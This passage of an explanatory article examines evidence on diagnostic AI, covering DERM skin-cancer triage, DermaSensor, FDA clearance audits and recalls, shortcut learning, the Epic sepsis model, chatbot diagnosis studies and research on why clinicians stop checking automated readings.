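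Dermatologists who saw the network's scores identified all 38 melanomas, including 7 that the network had scored below its threshold and 6 that they had missed without it. However, 38 melanomas are too few to rule out a true sensitivity as low as 91%. The dermatologists also had good reason to stay alert, because 7 of the network's 176 benign readings were wrong, or 1 in 25. In the example above of a clinic with 1,000 lesions, only 4 of the program's 831 benign readings would be wrong, or about 1 in 208.

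### How DERM decides who sees a doctor

Unlike assistive tools, DERM can send patients home without a dermatologist seeing their pictures. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) explains why the health service wants this. British dermatology departments receive 1.2 million referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, of which only 6% turn out to be cancer. A 2021 report counted 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 unfilled full-time posts. As a result, people with painful skin diseases such as psoriasis wait longer.

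About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are unsuitable for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms, soles, nails or mucous membranes. If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient receives the result with "safety-netting" advice on what to watch for and when to come back. A dermatologist remotely reviews lesions with any other label. The algorithm is fixed, so its behaviour changes only when the company installs a new version. An assessment costs £30, and a second read by one of the company's own dermatologists adds £17.

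A patient whose lesion is labelled benign may still have a skin condition that needs treatment. DERM recognises six types of benign lesion and two precancerous types, whereas a dermatologist would often diagnose another skin condition and treat it at the same visit. NICE's clinical experts worried that patients would simply move from the urgent queue to the routine one.

### Two years of DERM's results

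The largest set of results comes from the company's post-market surveillance, the tracking of a device's performance after it goes into use. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues for the Medical University of Vienna's *AI in Dermatology Summit 2026*, covers 150,854 patients from 31 services between December 2023 and November 2025. All six authors work for Skin Analytics. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, so at least 34,000 patients had no lesion assessed, which fits the share that NICE describes as unsuitable.

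The company knew the final outcome for 90,236 lesions. The table gives DERM's sensitivity for each type, with the number missed calculated from it.

| Lesion type | Lesions | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, all stages | 1,889 | 96.9% (96.1–97.6) | about 59 |
| Invasive melanoma only | about 1,000 (estimated) | 98.1% (97.1–98.8) | about 19 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% (97.5–98.6) | about 44 |
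| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% (97.5–98.2) | about 114 |
| Precancerous lesions | 2,651 | 94.6% (93.7–95.4) | about 143 |

The width of the interval implies roughly 1,000 invasive melanomas, a number the poster does not give. About two thirds of the 59 missed melanomas were therefore still in situ, confined to the top layer of the skin, where they cannot yet spread. A delay matters less for these patients, though some in situ melanomas become invasive if not removed.

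McLauchlan and colleagues report that DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.9% for melanoma. Clearing all 90,236 lesions without examining them would have given a value of 97.9%, because only 1,889 were melanomas. The difference of two percentage points is a large reduction in risk, from about 1 melanoma in 48 lesions overall to roughly 1 in 700 among those DERM cleared. For all skin cancers together, the reported value is 99.5%, or 1 cancer in 200 cleared lesions, compared with 89.3% for clearing everything.

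These results are more informative than any the company had before. EADV's *Delving deeper into the potential of AI* (2023) led with a 100% detection rate for melanoma, which was based on 59 melanomas, according to The Hospitalist. Finding all 59 is compatible with a true sensitivity of 94%. The estimate is now about 97%, based on 1,889 melanomas.

### Melanomas that both DERM and the dermatologist missed

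The company did not know the outcome for 26,183 (22.5%) of the lesions DERM assessed. If these resembled the others, they would include about 17 more missed melanomas and sensitivity would stay the same. If they included 50 melanomas that DERM had cleared and nobody had followed up, sensitivity would fall to 94.4%. The data are more complete than those NICE saw in 2025, when the company could use the outcomes of only 27,747 of 85,955 lesions to calculate sensitivity for a recent version.

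The way the company established the outcomes creates a bigger uncertainty. To avoid verification bias, a dermatologist gave every lesion in the study a second read. Biopsies confirmed the cancers, but many of the benign diagnoses relied on the dermatologist's opinion. The known misses are therefore mostly melanomas that DERM classified as benign and a dermatologist caught. If both DERM and the dermatologist mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, no biopsy followed, and the study counted DERM's benign reading as correct.

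The software's measured sensitivity depends on how independently the dermatologists judged. The Hospitalist reports that Dr Andrew, one of the researchers on the 2023 study, acknowledged that the AI may have influenced the dermatologist's opinion. Automation bias can therefore affect the study's results as well as patients, because a reviewer who trusts the software too much makes its sensitivity look higher. However, NICE notes that in the earlier evaluation at two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge, which suggests that they did not simply accept its readings.

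NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone finds 95% of cancers, a professional's review raises this to about 98%, which means the reviewer catches three of every five cancers that DERM misses. If dermatologists caught the same share in the surveillance data, the 59 known misses would be three-fifths of a total of about 98, and DERM's sensitivity for melanoma would be 94.9% instead of 96.9%. That is still high, and close to the company's original target of 95%.

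The same problem affects comparisons with doctors. Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper for NHS England, compared DERM with dermatologists by negative predictive value. Dermatologists were right 98.9% of the time when they ruled out melanoma face to face, and DERM was right 99.8% of the time at a similar rate of disease. Melanomas that nobody biopsied could partly explain a difference of under one percentage point. NICE also considered two studies that compared DERM with clinicians directly. In one, DERM found 94.0% of cancers and remote dermatologists found 97.0%. In the other, DERM found 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patient in person found 93.8%. The confidence intervals overlapped in both studies, and neither tested whether the methods were equivalent.

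### Ordinary moles and doubtful ones

DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists diagnosed as benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. The rates differ because dermatologists biopsy lesions that might be cancer and leave plainly harmless ones alone, so the benign lesions they biopsy are the ones that look most like melanoma or another cancer. DERM flags most of these because it also judges by appearance and the company set its thresholds low to miss few cancers.

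A separate study of a version called DERM+ supports this explanation. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics and colleagues recruited patients whose lesions doctors had already selected for biopsy. DERM+ cleared 24.4% of the harmless lesions, almost the same share. It found 93.7% of the 126 melanomas, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 88% to 97%.

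McLauchlan and colleagues conclude that autonomous use of DERM could prevent nearly nine in ten assessments of clinically benign lesions and nearly one in four unnecessary biopsies. The avoided assessments would mostly be of easy cases, which are very numerous but each take a dermatologist little time. In the difficult cases, a flag adds little information, because DERM flags about 97% of the melanomas and 76% of the harmless lesions that doctors biopsy. A benign reading is more useful in these cases, because a harmless lesion is nearly eight times as likely as a melanoma to get one.

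The estimates of DERM's specificity that NICE considered range from 45.0%, in a study of patients whom dermatologists also saw in person, to 73.4% in live services. The company's economic model assumed 42%. If a hospital refers many doubtful lesions, DERM will clear less than 87% of the harmless ones.

### What NICE allowed, and on what conditions

In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for use in the health service for three years while the company collects more evidence. The company must confirm each year that the evidence collection is on track, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if it is not. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 without changing the recommendations and now lists it as HTG746 (formerly HTE24).

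NICE changed its recommendation to this position after interested parties challenged its advisory committee's conclusions and a review panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's own framework for promising but unproven technologies. The panel accepted that DERM would miss no more cancers than a dermatologist reviewing the same lesion, and that autonomous use could roughly halve urgent referrals to dermatologists.

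Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy regularly and, where necessary, add safeguards such as review by a professional or a national system of oversight. The review is compulsory for patients with black or brown skin. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) defines this group as types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it reacts to the sun.

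The company's data on these patients showed no missed cancers, but skin cancer is rare among them. Fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses are in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups. At that rate, the 1,889 melanomas in the surveillance data would include fewer than ten from these groups. Even if the AI detected all of nine melanomas, its true sensitivity could still be only 66%. The compulsory review is a reasonable response to so little evidence, but it relies on clinicians, who are also less accurate on dark skin, as Skin Analytics pointed out to NICE. A dermatologist who is unsure of a lesion may also be more willing to accept the AI's benign label.

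The evidence plan suggests, but does not require, that the company check for automation bias (over-trust in the AI) by tracking how often the reviewer and DERM disagree. A falling rate could mean that reviewers have stopped looking properly, or equally that a new version of DERM is better. The company would need to compare the disagreements with biopsy results to tell which.

### Opposition and expansion

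The British Association of Dermatologists objected to how hospitals were adopting the service. It said that the dermatologists who review cases for Skin Analytics should belong to each hospital's own skin cancer team, and that hospitals should consider the cost of photographing patients twice. The company's *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) counters that its reviewers are qualified NHS consultants and that the guideline the association relied on was 17 years old and not mandatory. Its earlier *Response to the British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2022) cites delays in ordinary care, where only 62% of patients with an urgent referral for suspected skin cancer were seeing a specialist within 14 days.

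The delays are a good reason to want a tool like DERM, because a cancer can grow while the patient waits, but they do not show how many cancers DERM misses. The British Association of Dermatologists' point about teams is somewhat relevant to safety, because a reviewer outside the hospital may never hear the biopsy result and so may not learn which readings to doubt. The association does not oppose AI itself, but it has asked for a clear regulatory framework and proper clinical input when the health service chooses its tools.

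Autonomous use began in one NHS service in December 2024. Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas report a sensitivity of 97.3% for all skin cancers over its first 10,737 cases in *Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World’s First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*. Sensitivity is harder to measure when no dermatologist examines the lesions the AI clears, because a missed cancer is counted only if the patient comes back and someone links the later diagnosis to the AI's earlier decision. NICE's evidence plan lists the national cancer registry as a possible data source. Checking discharged patients against the registry a year or two later would reveal many of the missed cancers.

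*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the health service in South East England began introducing DERM in all 18 of its hospital trusts. The three-year roll-out covers another 9 million people. Twenty-five trusts in England already used DERM, and Skin Analytics says DERM has assessed more than 250,000 patients and detected more than 25,000 cancers so far. The company expects the roll-out to free about 27,000 appointments a year in the region. If each freed appointment represents one discharged patient, and DERM performs as it did in the surveillance data, it will discharge about 135 people a year with an undetected skin cancer, nearly 40 of them with a melanoma. Dermatologists working without DERM would also miss some cancers, possibly as many, but nobody has yet followed up enough discharged patients to know.

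Skin Analytics (2026) announced in June that DERM Zero had received certification for autonomous assessments on a standard smartphone. The surveillance data come from pictures that trained staff took with a dermoscope, so they are a poor guide to how well DERM Zero works on pictures taken in other ways.

University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,300 patients, family doctors and other people. Respondents cared most about avoiding missed cancers, and preferred an AI tool used by a clinician at the surgery to one they would use alone at home.

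### DermaSensor in the family doctor's surgery

DermaSensor, the light-scattering device that the FDA authorised in 2024, shows the family doctor either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor", and the doctor then decides whether to refer the patient. ConsultantLive's *DermaSensor Aids PCPs in Spotting Skin Cancer* reports that the main trial, DERM-SUCCESS, ran at 22 clinics in the United States and Australia. The manufacturer, also called DermaSensor, reports results for 1,579 lesions on 1,005 patients. Tissue examination confirmed 224 cancers, and the device flagged 96% of them.

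The reported negative predictive value was 97%, meaning that about 1 in 33 "Monitor" results was wrong. Clearing every lesion would have given a value of 86%. These figures imply that the device cleared about 300 lesions, including about 9 cancers, and flagged nearly 1,300, of which about 1 in 6 was cancer. Medical Device Network reported a specificity of 23% for the company's two main trials combined. Doctors had biopsied all the lesions in those trials, so the low figure probably has the same cause as DERM's 23.7%.

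Clinical Trials Arena's *DermaSensor's skin cancer detection device helps clinicians in published study* gives a sensitivity of 96% on lighter skin and 92% on darker skin among more than 1,000 patients. The main trial included 224 cancers, so few can have been on dark skin, and the gap may be due to chance. It is also unclear how well the device works on lesions that worry the patient rather than the doctor. Jaklitsch and colleagues examined this in a 2025 study in dermatology clinics, which DermaSensor lists among its later evidence.

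DermaSensor also reports that, in a study of 108 American family doctors and more than 10,000 lesion assessments, the doctors failed to refer 18.0% of cancers without the device's result and 8.6% with it. Doctors can miss fewer cancers just by referring more patients, so the benefit depends on how many more harmless lesions they referred.

Doctors using the device still missed 8.6% of cancers. If the device flagged 96% of the cancers in this study too, they would have missed only 4% by referring every lesion it flagged. More than half of the cancers they missed would then be ones the device had flagged but they chose not to refer. They apparently missed more cancers by rejecting correct readings than by accepting wrong ones, although accepting wrong readings is the usual worry about assisted use.

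## What approved products were tested on and how they fare after release

Few diagnostic AI products have as much public evidence as DERM and DermaSensor. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries as of its September 4, 2026 update, about three quarters of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The number of authorised devices is somewhat higher, because the FDA adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision, according to the agency's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Several teams have read hundreds of these summaries to find out how the makers tested their products.

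### What a clearance requires

Almost all of these devices reached the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker names a similar device already on sale, the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same purpose and is about as safe and effective. The law does not always require a clinical study for this, and the predicate may never have had one either. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a recalled device can serve as a predicate.

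Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* that small risks may build up over generations of products. Suppose a first program misses 5% of cancers, and each successor misses one percentage point more than its predicate, the earlier product it is compared with. The fifth successor misses 10%, twice as many as the original, although no single comparison looked alarming.

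A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate goes through the De Novo route, as DermaSensor did. High-risk devices usually need premarket approval. To get it, the maker must prove that the device is safe and effective with evidence about the device itself, normally from clinical trials. Of the 903 AI devices that Windecker's team examined, 877 had 510(k) clearance, 22 had come through De Novo and only 2 had premarket approval.

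Clearance by similarity makes sense for a modest update to a well-understood program. The FDA also sees documents that the public does not, and Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues accept in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that a lack of published evidence does not prove weak oversight. But a hospital choosing between two products can't use unpublished evidence to compare them.

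To get European certification, the CE mark, a maker compiles a clinical evaluation and does not need a predicate. For nearly all diagnostic software, an independent company called a notified body checks the evaluation before sale. Software whose mistakes could kill a patient belongs in class III, the highest risk class, which includes DERM. The evaluation can still rely on stored images, earlier publications or data from an equivalent device, and much of it stays private. Europe also has no dedicated public list of AI devices, so nobody can audit them in the same way.

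### What the public summaries report

The audits covered different sets of devices and counted different things. Lin's team read the summaries of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023, and Windecker's team did the same for 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Abulibdeh's team examined 1,357 devices authorised up to December 2025, following the links in their summaries to ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials.

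| Audit | Devices | With prospective evidence | With data by sex | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 53 (7.7%) | 49 (7.1%) | 40 (5.8%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 (5.9%) | 145 (16.1%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | not reported | not reported | 60 (6.3%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 30 (2.2%) | 5 (0.4%) | not counted |

In Windecker's sample, 505 summaries (55.9%) reported a clinical study, 218 stated that there had been none, and 180 did not address the question. About half of the 505 omitted the study design, so the true number of prospective studies is probably higher than the 53 reported. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial. Summaries for 183 devices, or one in five of the sample, reported sensitivity.

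Abulibdeh's team found that only 3 of 1,357 devices had a trial measuring outcomes such as death or serious illness, but this count is a minimum. Their search found registered trials only if the FDA summary linked to them, so it would miss a trial that a university ran after clearance. They found 30 prospective trials, whereas Windecker's team had already found 53 prospective studies in a smaller sample. Still, Lin's team also found only 3 devices whose summaries reported patient outcomes, so the shortage is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

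Results for separate groups of patients are scarcer still. Lin's team found 37 devices with accuracy reported by age, 17 by race or ethnicity and 1 by skin tone. Reporting seems to be improving. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices authorised in 2024. The sex of the people in the test data was reported for 43.5% of these devices, and their race or ethnicity for 15.5%. This information is useful, but it does not show how well a device worked for each group.

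Few published studies of radiology AI report enough to judge how accurate a product is for different groups of patients. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies of 252 radiology products. In 392 of the studies, the patients were described by sex, age or race, but only 77 gave both the size of each group and the product's accuracy in it. Newer studies were no more likely than older ones to report accuracy by group.

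Walston's team worked out how much an average can hide. If a group makes up a share x of the people with the disease and the overall sensitivity is S, the lowest possible sensitivity in that group is

1 − (1 − S) / x,

which happens when every missed case falls in that group. Studies of Lunit Insight CXR, a chest X-ray program, reported an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If they also made up 47% of the patients with disease, sensitivity among women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47 = 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of cases, it could be zero. These are mathematical limits, and nothing suggests that Lunit's program is anywhere near them. Real differences do occur, though. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 studies, found lower sensitivity or more missed disease among minority patients in several of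 them.

### What recalls can reveal

Roughly one AI device in twenty has been recalled, which in the United States can mean a correction as well as a removal from sale. Lee's team found that 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance. That share is inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. In the team's survival analysis, which allows for this, recalls were still more frequent in the first year, with about 3.4% of devices recalled in the year after clearance and another 3.1% over the following two years combined.

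Devices without a clinical study were recalled more often. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices from Windecker's sample and found recalls for 7.8% of those with no study, 2.6% of those with one, and 7.2% of those whose summary did not include this information. Most of the gap disappeared once they accounted for other differences between the devices, including whether the software was built into a machine (12.1% recalled) or stood alone (2.1%). For a typical device that combines software and hardware and has no earlier safety warnings, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the difference.

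Lee's team did find a clear association after adjustment, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for products without clinical validation. They did not adjust for hardware, which may explain the disagreement.

Recalls are a poor measure of wrong readings, because devices can miss many diagnoses without being recalled. Lin's list of causes includes a faulty locking mechanism and grease that left marks on head scans, as well as errors that could mislead a doctor, such as flipped images or another patient's scan being displayed. The stated reason was "low sensitivity" for only one of the 40 recalled devices. A program that misses one cancer in ten is working as designed, and a doctor who learns of a missed cancer two years later has little reason to report it as a malfunction.

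### The X-ray program that recognised hospitals

A product can do well in a fair test and still perform worse at another hospital. John Zech and colleagues showed this in a 2018 study of 158,323 chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional neural network to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those two institutions but 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

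About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH. A program that could tell the two sources apart could therefore predict pneumonia fairly well without looking at the lungs. Zech's team trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, partly because of the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia, but that information was no help in predicting pneumonia on the X-rays from Indiana.

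The researchers tested this explanation by changing the mix of training images. When both training hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network's accuracy rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in disease rates caused the problem.

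Developers repeated the mistake during the pandemic, when many trained COVID-19 programs on positive X-rays from one set of sources and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that such programs relied on markers and other signs of where an X-ray came from, and did much worse at new hospitals. The remedy is to balance the training data and test at hospitals that supplied none of it. Buyers can rarely check whether a maker did so, since 564 of the 691 summaries that Lin's team read did not give the number of test sites.

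### The sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases

The Epic Sepsis Model uses a patient's electronic record to calculate their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, sold the model as part of its software without an FDA clearance, and more than half of US hospitals came to use it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model's scores against the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's own documents.

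At the alert threshold the Michigan team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite these figures as a warning about untested products. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis. Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing records and treatment to decide who had sepsis and when it began, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The clinical definition is the one that matters to a hospital, because an alert that comes after the doctor has started treatment is too late to help.

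Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. A 2024 Michigan study examined when the original model gave its scores. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. When the researchers used only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, this fell to 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Much of the model's accuracy had apparently come from signs that doctors already suspected an infection.

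When COVID-19 reached 24 US hospitals in 2020, the share of patients who triggered the same model's sepsis alerts rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. Alerts rose because the wards had suddenly filled with feverish, breathless patients, not because the software had changed. Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off.

### How errors change while the program stays the same

Challen and colleagues describe an eye-scan program that worked well on images from one make of scanner but failed on another until its developers adapted it. They also describe a model for predicting kidney injury that raised more false alarms as the condition became rarer.

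Suppose a hypothetical program's scores form a bell curve with a mean of 0 for healthy people and another with a mean of 2.5 for people with the disease. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the program flags every score above 1. The table shows how three changes affect its results for 10,000 patients. In the first, a new scanner produces paler images, which lowers every score by 0.5. In the second, the old scanner is used, but patients with the disease arrive at an earlier stage, which lowers their mean score to 1.8. In the third, shown in the last column, the disease becomes a quarter as common.

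| Per 10,000 patients | At the start | New scanner | Earlier disease | Rarer disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 93% | 84% | 79% | 93% |
| Specificity | 84% | 93% | 84% | 84% |
| Cases missed | 13 | 32 | 42 | 3 |
| False alarms | 1,555 | 655 | 1,555 | 1,579 |
| Share of patients flagged | 17.4% | 8.2% | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10.7% | 20.4% | 9.2% | 2.9% |

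The new scanner more than doubles the number of missed cases, yet the clinicians will probably think the program has improved, because the share of its flags that are correct doubles. A hospital can easily catch this by recording the share of patients flagged on each scanner. With 100 patients a day, daily flags drop from about 17 to 8, so the hospital can see the change within a week, without waiting for biopsy results.

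That check is nearly useless for the other two changes. The hospital can detect that disease has become rarer by tracking how many flagged patients turn out to be ill. A shift toward earlier-stage disease is the most dangerous of the three changes and the hardest to detect, because the number of flags and the share that are correct hardly change. The hospital has to look for disease among the patients the program cleared. Even a thorough examination of 1,000 of them would find about 5 missed cases instead of the usual 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Linking every cleared patient to later diagnoses is more reliable but takes months or years.

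Before putting a program into use, a hospital can at least run it on its own recent patients without showing clinicians the results, as the Michigan researchers in effect did with the sepsis model. If the hospital finds a problem, the maker may need to retrain the program. Makers can agree certain future changes with the FDA in advance so that those updates don't need a new clearance, but only 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

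### Chatbots and written case histories

Doctors also use general-purpose chatbots, which usually have not been cleared for diagnosis or tested on a defined group of patients. The evidence on their performance comes mostly from written cases. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed well-trained physicians at diagnosis, choosing tests and managing patients. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and current models are considerably stronger.

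The study, by Peter Brodeur, Thomas Buckley and colleagues, tested the model on several kinds of material, including 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of these cases, and its first choice was right in 52%. In another set, graders scored how well each answer explained its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers and attending physicians on 28 of 80, but these scores favour fluent writers and are weak evidence of who would treat the patient better.

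The most relevant part of the study used the records of just under 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department. The model and two attending physicians each gave a second opinion from the text available at three stages of the visit, and other physicians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. At the first stage, just after a nurse had assessed the patient, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in about two thirds of cases, compared with about 55% and 50% for the two physicians. There were too few patients to establish the size of that lead. The physicians also did not see the patients in person.

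In all of these cases, a professional had decided what to write down before the model received the case. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested chatbots without that help in an experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Given the full text of a medical scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. Volunteers who acted out the same scenarios and described the symptoms to the chatbots themselves identified a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge. Chatbot users left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions.

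Results from real consultations are more encouraging when a clinician uses the software. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits. Clinicians who received warnings from a language model about possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than colleagues who did not, according to physicians who reviewed a sample of the records. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say that they felt better. The reduction in errors may have been too small to show up in patients' reports. Both organisations had an interest in a good result.

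None of this applies to pictures: in Lynch's test, even much newer chatbots were poor at naming skin lesions.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including checking training data for bias and recording how a system performs in use. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties, *The National Law Review* reported. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as the triage of emergency patients, and from August 2, 2028 to products already covered by other safety laws, which include most diagnostic devices. Until then, makers of diagnostic AI in Europe mainly have to follow the existing rules for medical devices.

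The US FDA is considering less review for some products. In December 2025 it asked for comments on a petition to exempt four kinds of radiology software, including programs that help diagnose suspected cancers, from 510(k) review under certain conditions. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the log of its device centre, lists a further notice about the exemption on September 16. Makers of exempt software would not file a 510(k), so auditors would have no public 510(k) summary to read.

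In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and asked for responses. The agency proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that badly set rules could delay useful products.

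Much software that gives diagnostic advice in text needs no FDA clearance. Under a 2016 law, software for health professionals is not a medical device if it does not analyse images or signals and the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A program that suggests diagnoses from a written history may therefore be exempt, but one that reads a photograph of a mole cannot be. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance to let exempt software give a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate. The exemption requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but makers do not have to show that clinicians actually check it.

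## Why people stop checking a machine that is usually right

A clinician who can check a program's advice may still not do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator mostly to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a mostly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

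Even an alert operator may be unable to judge the machine. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the operator can only decide whether its output seems acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should override the computer's output. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". A dermatologist who reviews DERM's readings is in much the same position. Nobody can retrace the calculation behind a "benign" label, so the dermatologist can only assess the image independently and compare the result with DERM's.

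Watching for rare signals gets harder over time, but "impossible" is too strong a word for it in a clinic. Mackworth's observers missed about 16% of signals in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in later half hours, so they still caught most of them. Clinicians also work through one case after another instead of staring at a dial, and radiologists found rare cancers on screening films before any software helped them.

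Bainbridge worried about skill as well as attention. Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it and seeing the results, and they forget what they do not use. An expert operator who has only monitored for years may have become an inexperienced one, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. She suspected that the automated plants of her time still relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 paper on overseeing AI agents, summarizes the argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer". *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds that research on joint human and automated checking has usually taken the person's ability as given. But skills fade too slowly to explain why people can stop checking within minutes.

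### The gauge experiment

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues showed this in a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992). Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. They were also responsible for four gauges, which software monitored for them.

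A gauge's needle drifted off centre sixteen times in each ten-minute block. The software usually lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the needle and press a key. The researchers told participants that the software was not completely reliable, that they had to catch whatever it missed, and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks.

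In the constant condition, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, 14 of 16 for half of the participants and 9 of 16 for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but a large gap had opened after about 20 minutes. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal version, reports that participants in the variable condition detected 82% of the faults that the software missed, while those in the constant condition detected 33%. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but never caught up.

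Within the range tested, people's attention clearly depended more on whether the software's accuracy was constant than on how high it was. Participants whose software missed 7 of the 16 faults in every block were no better at catching the missed faults than those whose software missed 2. This surprised the researchers, although the subgroups were small and the study could have missed a modest difference. Person and software together caught more faults when the software alternated between catching 14 and catching 9 than when it always caught 14. With the constant software, a person who finds a third of the other 2 faults brings the total to about 14.7. The alternating software caught only 11.5 on average, but a person who finds 82% of the remaining 4.5 brings the total to 15.2.

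In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the participants' only task. They found nearly all the faults the software missed, however reliable it was. In this simulation, therefore, people became complacent only when other tasks competed for their attention, as they usually do for clinicians.

Applying the percentages to clinics would be a mistake because even the better software missed a fault every five minutes, whereas a dermatologist might review benign readings for days before finding a wrong one. Parasuraman's team suspected that complacency would also limit performance with software that was right more than 99% of the time, but they did not test this.

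### Attention, training and expertise

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and a task that a machine handles well is the obvious one to neglect. They may look at the raw evidence less often, or look at it but give it too little weight.

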